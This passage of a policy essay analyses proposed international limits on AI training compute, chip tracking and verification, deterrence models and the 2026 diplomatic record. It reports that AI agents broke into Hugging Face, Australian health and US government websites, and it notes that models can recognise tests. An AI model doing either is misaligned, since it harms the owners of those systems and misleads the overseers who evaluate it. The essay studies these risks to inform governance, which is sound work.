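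### How the limits compare with current models

The ban would apply well below the level of today's best models. Scher and colleagues say DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, the first of which was GPT-4.

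Companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train their newest models. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If that pace continued from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest training runs of late 2026 would use roughly 2 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, thousands of times the proposed limit. Growth may have slowed, so this is only a rough guide.

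The drafters set the limit low because nobody knows where the danger begins and because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute. They describe their numbers as guesses that experts would need to revise.

Other proposals would allow much larger training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans, four of which set a limit on training compute. MIRI's limit is 10²⁴ FLOP. Another plan would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the other two, including one by Miotti and colleagues, would ban it above 10²⁷.

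A lower limit leaves a wider safety margin but is harder to enforce, because breaking it takes fewer chips. MIRI's figures imply that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A secret project would therefore need about 32 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and about 32,000 to reach 10²⁷. No inspectorate could find every group of 32 chips. But with 2025 methods, a cheat who used that many to break MIRI's limit would produce a model no better than those already available that year. Inspectors' ability to find a project large enough to approach the dangerous level matters much more.

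### AI chips and enriched uranium

Supporters of a treaty often compare AI chips with enriched uranium, which inspectors have tracked for decades. AI chips have fewer suppliers. More than a dozen countries mine uranium, while one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced processors and three companies make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track nearly all new chips and could halt production if tracking failed. But China's chip industry is growing, so any treaty would also have to cover its factories.

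The chips that companies have already sold are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest but might still fail to account for about a million. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone.

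Large data centres are about as easy to spot as nuclear plants. One analysis of satellite images found every data centre in its sample that drew more than ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all the smaller ones. Researchers estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above that size. The IAEA already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, so visiting the large data centres would be a similar-sized job. Smaller data centres look much like ordinary commercial buildings, and they do not leave telltale particles as uranium enrichment does. Koopmanschap and Barten add that other countries could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government actively hid it.

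Peaceful and dangerous uses overlap more for chips than for uranium. Most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%, so an inspector can measure the difference. The same AI chips can run a customer service chatbot or train a banned model. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors would have to look so closely at military and commercial secrets that governments would refuse them entry. Vaynman and Volpe would prefer a cartel of leading states and companies that made military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware.

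Their objection is strongest against treaties that ban military uses. MIRI's inspectors would check whether chips are training a large new model, whatever its purpose, which is easier than checking for military use. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so slower cables could rule out training. A cartel that separated military from civilian systems would also do little about a company that lost control of a commercial model.

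The comparison with uranium is weakest in how the amount needed changes over time. The IAEA's 25-kilogram benchmark for a bomb has stood for decades because the physics does not change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If uranium followed the same trend, 25 kilograms would shrink to about 100 grams in five years. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to be the first verification method to fail. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones would become more expensive as the compute needed fell, but would remain possible for longer.

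### When training gets cheaper or more dispersed

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Better methods for training one model across many distant sites would also make cheating easier, since each site could be small. Inspectors might have little warning of either change.

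Limits on research are meant to slow this progress, but ideas are much harder to detect than data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including search warrants, whistleblower protections and reviews of training code. Scher warns that some are not ready for use and others may prove undesirable.

The best reply is that AI research still takes skilled people and large experiments. The MIRI drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview and keep track of. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as the United States and other countries did for former Soviet weapons scientists through a centre set up in 1994. A researcher who had a dangerous idea at home would usually need many chips to test it.

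This reply gets weaker as AI does more of the research, because a project with fewer people has fewer potential whistleblowers. The MIRI drafters warned that if models could do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what people used them for as well as training, which would be more intrusive and might be impossible. They thought a treaty could concentrate on training given the models of August 2025, because merely running those models would not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer.

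The drafters believed that their treaty would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this in the conference version published in July 2026. But METR found that progress at Anthropic has sped up, probably with AI's help, so by December 2026 a treaty that checked training but not the use of existing models would already have a serious gap.

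The drafters also acknowledge that no government has the political will to adopt their plan. MIRI replies that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or a change in public opinion could make governments act quickly. That is a good reason to design and test the checks in advance. But if governments become willing only after AI can do most of its own research, the plan may no longer be enough.

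### Local officials and national companies

A government that meant to comply might still fail to control its officials. Beijing rewards local leaders for growth and investment, and a successful AI company brings both. During a clean-air campaign that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. The illegal CFC-11 production was mainly in the same two provinces. A local government could likewise warn a favoured AI laboratory before an inspection or help it soften a safety report.

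American officials have similar temptations. US states compete to attract data centres, and the federal government may be reluctant to restrain companies whose lead it is trying to extend.

A treaty can avoid relying on local officials by using chipmakers' sales records and placing foreign inspectors at the main sites. China already lets IAEA inspectors work alongside its own nuclear agencies, which answer to the Communist Party, so inspections can be useful even where no regulator is politically independent. Local officials' ability to hide a laboratory is also limited, since it would still need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The danger is much greater if the national government joins in the deception. Koopmanschap and Barten did not study how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, although their treaty would depend on it.

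### Punishing a nuclear-armed state

The MIRI draft allows members to use force, but nobody could safely bomb data centres in the United States or China. The RAND researcher Karl Mueller warns in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that attacking a rival's AI programme could lead to a major war. In the same volume, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI would not let a country reliably destroy or block all of a rival's nuclear weapons. If he is right, a government that cheated would gain less than its rivals feared, so they would have less reason to attack it. But his argument assumes that the cheating government keeps control of its AGI, which supporters of a treaty doubt.

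Sanctions would be safer, but the draft's council could not call for them against the United States or China unless that country voted for them. Either country could still impose sanctions on its own. The drafters also mention chips that would stop working unless several governments renewed their licences. These could punish a country that cheated without a missile strike, but the drafters think secure versions are probably two to five years away. Neither government would readily give the other the power to shut down part of its economy.

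The simplest penalty is for the other side to resume its own AI programme. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, tests this in a model of two countries that agree to pause. In the main example, a country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time. If it is caught, its rival restarts and both get 1. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, because

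0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

Checks can deter cheating even if they would miss most attempts. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so deterrence offers little reassurance if one success could be fatal.

The penalty also works only if the rival would actually resume the race. In Gan's example, the rival gets 1 by resuming and 0.6 by waiting, but survival is valued at only a quarter as much as strategic control. If survival were worth more than three quarters as much as control, the rival would do better to wait, and its threat would not be credible. Greater fear of catastrophe therefore gives governments more reason to sign a treaty but makes their threats to resume the race harder to believe.

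Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that governments publicly agree that any future superintelligence should deny cheaters the benefits of cheating. A government that expected to build a fair-minded AI might then fear that the AI would turn against it if it cheated. This would take little effort to try, but it would not deter anyone who expected the AI simply to obey.

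### How much time imperfect checks could buy

Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 10²⁸ FLOP with current methods, a few times more than the largest training runs of late 2026 probably use. Suppose also that a country secretly keeps some H100s, gets no new chips, and can train for a year. It would have to wait until better methods had cut the compute needed to what its chips could supply in a year of training.

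| H100s in the secret project | Wait if the compute needed falls threefold a year | Wait if research limits halve that pace | Wait if AI doubles that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.2 years | 10.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 10,000 | 3.1 years | 6.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 100,000 | 1.1 years | 2.1 years | 6 months |

The training itself would add another year. But without an agreement, companies might take about a year to reach 10²⁸ FLOP, so the waiting times are close to the delay an agreement would cause. If checks could find any project with more than 10,000 H100s, the delay would be about three years at the threefold pace.

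The estimate depends heavily on how much computation it takes to train a dangerous system. If 10²⁷ FLOP were enough, a secret project with 100,000 H100s could start immediately and finish training in about four months. If it took 10²⁹ FLOP, every waiting time at the threefold pace would be about two years longer. The secret chips would also wear out, and their owner could not easily replace them once inspectors were tracking new production.

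Gan uses a different method and reaches a somewhat shorter estimate. In the model, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because it can no longer learn from the leader's advances. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years a country that cheated would need only 5.7 months to catch up. Inspectors would then have to work faster, which would cost more. The agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after 18.9 months. It lasts 25.5 months if both countries also commit to the same safety research, and 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never works.

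These dates come from invented payoffs, so they are more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting how long a real pause would last. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months even during the pause. The MIRI draft would let the council limit chip production, which could make a pause last much longer. A rival with as much computing power as the leader would shorten the pause, because the rival could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

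A pause helps only if the world is safer when it ends. In Gan's scenario, racing at full speed carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. A two-year pause lowers that to 7% if the first country to finish can then prevent a disaster in the other. If it cannot, the risk is still 79%, mainly because the second country eventually builds the same technology with weaker safeguards.

### What each form of agreement has to check

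Most of these difficulties apply to bans. Milder agreements need much less checking, and governments could start some of them with existing institutions.

| Form of agreement | What other countries must check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Whether companies report serious accidents | Companies can hide accidents that harm nobody outside |
| Common tests | Whether testers get the real model and enough access to it | A state can withhold its best model, and models can recognise tests |
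| Advance notice of large training runs | Whether any large data centre is training a model without notice | Smaller projects escape notice |
| Ban above 10²⁷ FLOP | Whether anyone has about 32,000 undeclared H100s | The limit must fall as methods improve |
| Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, with research limits | Small groups of chips, and what researchers are working on | Nobody can check it completely |

Incident reporting can be checked without searching for chips, and victims such as Hugging Face do some of the checking. Shared tests require access to models, and the British and American institutes already have access to some companies' models. A government could break the agreement by withholding its best model from testers, even if it hid no chips, so these tests do more to build knowledge and trust than to prevent a secret project.

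Advance notice of large training runs is a useful middle step. In one possible path to the full treaty, MIRI places it after the two governments have begun tracking their own chips and opened secure lines between senior officials. Satellite images and power records could help expose a government that failed to give notice, and both sides would learn how well their checks worked before relying on them for their security.

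A ban on AI projects that use more than 10²⁷ FLOP looks feasible to check now if the United States and China admit inspectors, since most projects large enough to break it are visible. But at the current pace of progress, 10²⁷ FLOP would produce far more capable models each year. To stop capabilities from rising for four years, governments would have to lower the limit to about 10²⁵ FLOP, and inspectors would then have to find secret clusters of about 400 H100 chips instead of 32,000.

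## What governments have accepted and refused so far

No government has accepted an international limit on training compute, at 10²⁷ FLOP or any other level. But governments have been discussing AI safety together since 2023, and the documents they have signed are better evidence of what they will accept than any model or experiment.

### The summits

The main AI summits produced no binding rules. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. China did not join the ministers' joint statement there. The Paris summit of February 2025 paid much less attention to safety. About 60 countries, including China,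 signed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. In February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which contained only voluntary commitments. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

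More governments signed as the texts required less of them. The Council of Europe's treaty is binding, but it leaves out national defence and does not limit how capable a model may be.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI, both limited to non-military uses. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve as individuals for three years. They review existing research and publish a yearly summary that can inform policy but cannot tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and others discuss the panel's findings and compare their rules. Its chairs write a summary afterwards. Neither body can set standards, inspect laboratories or impose penalties.

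The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, a week after the panel's preliminary report. Secretary-General António Guterres said the meeting would "begin to turn science into shared action" and told governments not to wait (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

The United States objected even to this modest arrangement. In February 2026, 117 countries in the General Assembly voted for the panel's proposed members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel went ahead because no country has a veto in the Assembly. However, it depends on what American companies choose to publish or show it.

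A body that only reviews science can still prepare the way for a treaty. Governments set up the UN's climate panel in 1988, four years before they signed the climate convention. Leaving out military AI is probably a more lasting weakness, because other countries will find secret military projects the hardest to assess.

### The call for control

On 21 September 2026, just before world leaders spoke at the General Assembly, Finland and Norway led a group of governments in publishing a one-page statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It carried 22 names that day, those of the president of the European Commission and of leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, with two from Finland. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and the statement remained open to others.

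The signatories asked companies to adopt safety protocols with independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and call states together when AI passed certain levels of capability.

The last request goes further than any of the summit declarations because it describes much of what an AGI regime would need, but agreeing to explore an institution does not commit anyone to building it. The first request is also oddly incomplete, because only governments can make a company's tests mandatory and the signatories did not promise to do so.

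As of 22 September, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the statement, according to Stanciuc. Few of the countries that did sign have companies near the frontier of AI. But the Netherlands signed, and a Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. In theory, the signatories could still make access to those machines, or to their large markets, depend on safety rules. None of them proposed this in the statement, and it would mean a serious dispute with the United States.

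### Trump's refusal and the Security Council

In his speech to the Assembly the next day, President Trump flatly rejected international control of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme". *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that he compared warnings about AI with failed predictions about climate change and said they came from the same people. But he also said his government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

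Trump had already dismissed the danger itself. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly and give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Trump responded by calling the existential threat a "hoax" and saying that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president.

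Guterres disagreed in his own speech, arguing that Cold War rivals had recognised the need to manage a shared existential risk and that AI called for a similar response, according to 정 (2026) in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* ("First day of the UN General Assembly in New York: AI debate hotter than nuclear"). He proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

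On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council at a session France organised. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre (2026) in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. The Security Council can impose binding duties on states, but the United States and China can each veto them.

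Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, found these requests welcome but too weak. He wanted every country to license AI companies, halt the development of AI that improves itself, and exclude companies from its market if they could not meet basic safety requirements. A group of countries with large markets could exclude such companies without American or Chinese consent. Exclusion would put pressure on companies that depend on foreign customers, but very little on a military project.

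### The White House commitments

Six days after the Security Council session, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're going to police themselves." Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes that the document is not enforceable in court but leaves open the possibility that its measures could become law.

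The opinion article *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes the document in more detail. The document encourages each company to control its models during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said this committee would be the company's own board of directors. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company for ignoring them.

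AGI developed under this commitment would still be unregulated in the sense used in the first premise. California's law already requires more, because companies must report serious incidents to the state. The audits could be useful if the auditors were free to publish their findings. But a board that received an alarming report would have to choose between slowing the company down and keeping quiet, and its shareholders would often prefer that it keep quiet.

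### The Paris declaration

On 9 November President Macron of France gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on another declaration. Both governments and companies signed this one, unlike the September call.

They promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results, and share information about serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build in ways to shut them down, "including during training and internal use". That phrase covers models that never go on sale, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

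The other commitments are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They will comply with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, so a company based in a country with few standards has promised little. The signatories promised to share information about incidents but created no joint mechanism to do it. They said only that it was worth exploring whether one would help. The text sets no common limit on risk and contains no penalties. The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

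Governments published the Paris declaration on AI while its text and list of signatories were still changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands on 9 November. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Canadian version listed only transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities. The Dutch version also listed verification, but neither version explained who would verify what.

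The companies that signed included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but neither the United States nor China signed. Germany, Australia and most of the other countries behind the September call were not on the Dutch list either. Britain's signature may prove important because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement on AI when Britain chairs the G20, which includes both the United States and China.

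### China's position

In its official statements, China supports international rules much more than the United States does. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that AI must always remain under human control and supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern it. In July 2025 the Chinese government published an action plan that backed the UN's panel and Dialogue, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered in Shanghai. A safety framework that Chinese standards officials first published in 2024 lists AI escaping human control as a risk.

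The same documents contain demands that Washington would find hard to accept. The 2023 initiative opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and objects to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, which plainly include American export controls on chips. China would probably want those controls lifted or relaxed as part of any bargain. China also insists on respect for national sovereignty, and none of these documents offers foreign inspectors access to Chinese data centres.

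Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Some checks proposed for a compute treaty avoid this, because inspectors can count chips and measure power use without seeing a model. Others, such as rerunning a sample of the training, would be much more intrusive.

It is difficult to tell how much of China's support for a UN institution is sincere. As long as the United States refuses any such body, China can support one without having to accept its inspections. A serious American proposal for inspections of both countries would test that support, but no American government has made one.

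### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed on a few small steps. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi said that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a direct channel for AI incidents. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the visit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

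*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump had decided to rename artificial intelligence, so the title does not mean that the talks are about systems far more capable than people.

The two presidents were next due to meet at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the meeting to bring an exchange of good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping them under human control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

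An incident channel could be worth having. Without one, if an AI agent attacked a Chinese power company from an American data centre, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. Encouragingly, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months after agreeing on their hotline in June 1963. However, a hotline only helps if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

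Governments also cannot pass on what companies have not told them. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into the website of Australia's public health system, and told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox. If an American company took as long to tell Washington, a warning sent through the channel to Beijing would arrive weeks late.

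The two countries that matter most have agreed to talk, warn each other and compare tests. These are among the mildest forms of global governance, and neither has to slow down or let anyone check what it is doing.

### What the companies have proposed

Some AI companies have asked for tighter limits than their governments have. Since July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been discussing a standards body of their own, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Among other things, it would decide how companies report incidents. Görgen objects that the companies that failed to contain their agents would be writing the rules for them.

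On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would rise over time, but a developer could pass each one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

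OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring a model's ability by its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. More capable models tend to have lower perplexity. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on perplexity would not become outdated as training methods improved.

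Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it. Relying on it would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for success. That can make a model much better at long tasks, such as breaking into a network, without making it better at predicting text.

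Kaplan's objection is strong because perplexity is a poor measure of the abilities people fear most in an AI agent. A government inspector would also have to wait until a model was trained to measure its perplexity, whereas compute can be estimated before training starts. Waiting until then may be too late if the model is dangerous to its own developer.

Still, two leading rivals now publicly accept that there should be some limit, and are arguing about how to measure it. This weakens the common claim that the industry would never tolerate limits. It gives less reason to think companies would keep to them, because either rival can drop its promise when a competitor gets ahead, and neither proposal binds Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

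### The case that rivalry makes agreement impossible

Sceptics expected most of this. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, written in June 2023 for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, Thierer argued that calls to ban or pause AI were futile because many countries would never agree to give up abilities that their adversaries were developing. He recommended constant communication between governments, informal norms and professional standards, and said the United States should make sure it had the same technology as its rivals.

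Three years later, his forecast looks accurate. No country has agreed to a pause, and the new dialogue between Washington and Beijing closely resembles the communication he recommended.

Chatham House argued in March 2026 that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty, because it can regulate at home if it wants to. It added that most other countries care more about getting access to AI than about restricting it, and that international institutions cannot enforce anything against the leading powers. Governments also put far less money into AI than the companies do. When Britain founded its AI safety institute in 2023, it promised £100 million over two years, while one estimate put the largest cloud companies' investment in 2026 at $527 billion.

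Inspectors do not need to spend as much as the industry they inspect, so the difference in budgets matters less than it seems to. The International Atomic Energy Agency covers the world's civilian nuclear industry on a regular budget of less than half a billion euros a year. Hiring experts is harder, because AI companies can pay researchers many times what a public institute can.

Chatham House also wrote that competition between the two powers had brought discussions on global governance to a standstill. That was too strong, since the two governments reached an agreement six months later, but its main point holds because nothing they agreed to was binding.

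The larger difficulty is knowing why they refused. Sceptics blame rivalry, and Trump says he wants to keep America's lead. But he also says the existential threat is a hoax, and a president who believes that would reject a treaty even without competition from China. We can therefore infer little from his refusal about what an American president who took the danger seriously would do. Such a president might still refuse for fear of China. The sceptics have shown that agreement on limits is out of reach with the present leaders and their present beliefs, but not that it would stay out of reach if those changed.

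### Would a crisis change that?

Chatham House thinks a crisis could change those beliefs. In its view, a shock that concentrates harm and attracts attention can briefly break a deadlock, and governments make the best use of that time if institutions and draft agreements already exist. Its main examples of success are the responses to the Chernobyl disaster and the 2008 financial crisis.

Chernobyl's reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two binding conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency. One requires a country to promptly notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other provides for countries to help each other in an emergency. The drafters worked quickly partly because the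 agency had published guidelines on both subjects in the two years before, which supports Chatham House's advice to prepare.

But the conventions did not limit what anyone could build. The duty to notify does not cover nuclear weapons accidents, which states may report if they wish. A binding convention on the safety of nuclear power plants followed only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties. Other Chernobyl-type reactors kept running for decades. The disaster made agreement on early warning possible, which required little of the superpowers, but it did much less to make them accept outside control.

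The 2008 financial crisis led to the Basel III standards, agreed in 2010, under which banks had to fund much more of their lending with their shareholders' money. The basic minimum rose from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 7%, including a new buffer. Basel III has no legal force by itself, so national regulators put it into effect through their own laws. It is a useful example for AI because it shows that a non-binding standard can have a large effect when regulators everywhere want it.

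Governments wanted to cooperate on bank safety after the financial crisis because it had hit all the major economies at once and they broadly agreed on how it had spread. Chatham House lists both conditions. Each country also gained from having safer banks, even if others were slow to follow. A country that restrained its AI developers when others did not might lose a lead it valued, so the financial crisis is a weaker guide to whether rivals would accept limits on AGI.

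Chatham House acknowledges that not every crisis changes how the world is governed. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed strengthening the 1994 nuclear safety convention, but the United States and others opposed the amendment, and in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration. Of the three crises that Chatham House studied in detail, only the financial crisis led to substantial new international rules. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 led to very few, and governments responded to COVID-19 mostly on their own.

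### After the 2026 break-ins

The AI incidents of summer 2026 were a small test of the same idea. Within four months of OpenAI's disclosure in July, the Security Council had held its session, the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel, and two groups of countries had published declarations that cited or reflected the break-ins. Chernobyl also led first to rules on warning other countries. But governments adopted legally binding conventions within five months of the 1986 accident, whereas the steps they took in 2026 were all voluntary.

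The incidents affected the American government less than one might expect. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. A few days later, Trump endorsed self-regulation.

Defenders of the crisis thesis can reasonably reply that these incidents killed nobody and did limited damage, so they were not the kind of crisis Chatham House had in mind. But this reply makes the thesis hard to test, because defenders can dismiss any incident that doesn't lead to a treaty as too small.

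A larger crisis might not help either. If an American AI agent shut down Chinese hospitals, or a Chinese model helped someone make a pathogen, each government might blame the other, as both did over COVID-19, and speed up its own programme. Cooperation would be most likely after an accident that frightened both governments, had a clear cause, and left everyone able to recover. Nobody can count on such an accident, and in Bengio's account of a loss of control, humanity might not recover from the first truly serious one.

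Chatham House therefore advises governments to prepare treaty texts in advance, agree on which risks are unacceptable and give their AI safety institutes formal emergency powers. The incident channel and the common tests promised in Paris would help. But researchers have written the most detailed draft treaties so far, and no government has proposed one.

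## Whether a global regime could do more harm than good

The fourth premise is that common rules would not create greater dangers than the ones they reduced. It could be false if a treaty were so weak that people relied on protection it did not provide, or so strong that nobody could restrain the people who ran it.

### False reassurance

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and national audits and better security would cut it to 6%. A weak treaty alone would cut it only to 9%. If governments sign the treaty and then drop the national measures because the problem seems solved, the treaty will have raised the risk from 6% to 9%. Iraq's clean inspection record before 1991 similarly reassured other governments. A certificate for an AI system could mislead governments more easily, since tests cannot yet show that a system is safe.

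A regime may also promise more than it can deliver. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who promises to keep the chance of catastrophe below about 1% a month and to delay AI by no more than a year. In the main scenario, without new safety research, the risk from the most advanced model would be 57 times that limit. Researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times, which would take about 17 months even with all of a company's computing power. If safety research were only half as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep both promises, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

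Pausing AGI development can increase the total risk. Gan distinguishes the risk of using a model, which builds up every month, from the risk of moving to a stronger one. If use carries a risk of 0.5% a month and the move to AGI carries 10%, developing AGI over the next year brings a total risk of roughly 16%. Pausing for a year first adds another 6%, so the pause is worthwhile only if safety research in that year removes more than three eighths of the later 16%. METR rates the risk from current models as low, which suggests that using them adds little risk and favours a pause. But a treaty that stopped development without requiring safety research could delay AGI without making it safer.

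Honest reporting would help reduce false reassurance. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a team separate from the people managing the risks estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. A treaty body could publish such estimates, along with a list of what its inspectors cannot check.

### When careful developers stop and others continue

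The critic who replied to Yudkowsky thinks a flawed treaty would be worse than none, because careful companies would stop while authoritarian governments cheated, as the Soviet Union did on biological weapons. This critic fears a superintelligence trained by such a government more than a quick extinction. Anthropic expressed a milder version of this worry in 2026, when it argued that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian governments do not shape its rules.

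Whether the critic is right depends mostly on how far behind the cheats start and how easily inspectors can detect them. A government that cheated would have to make up the leader's head start with hidden chips, and without new American models to copy. If it starts g months behind, works at a fraction s of its former pace, and has a chance p of being caught each month, it draws level unnoticed with probability

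(1 − p)^(g ÷ s).

| Secret project | Months needed | Goes unnoticed if p is 2% | If p is 5% | If p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months behind, half speed | 4 | 92% | 81% | 66% |
| 8 months behind, half speed | 16 | 72% | 44% | 19% |
| 8 months behind, quarter speed | 32 | 52% | 19% | 3% |

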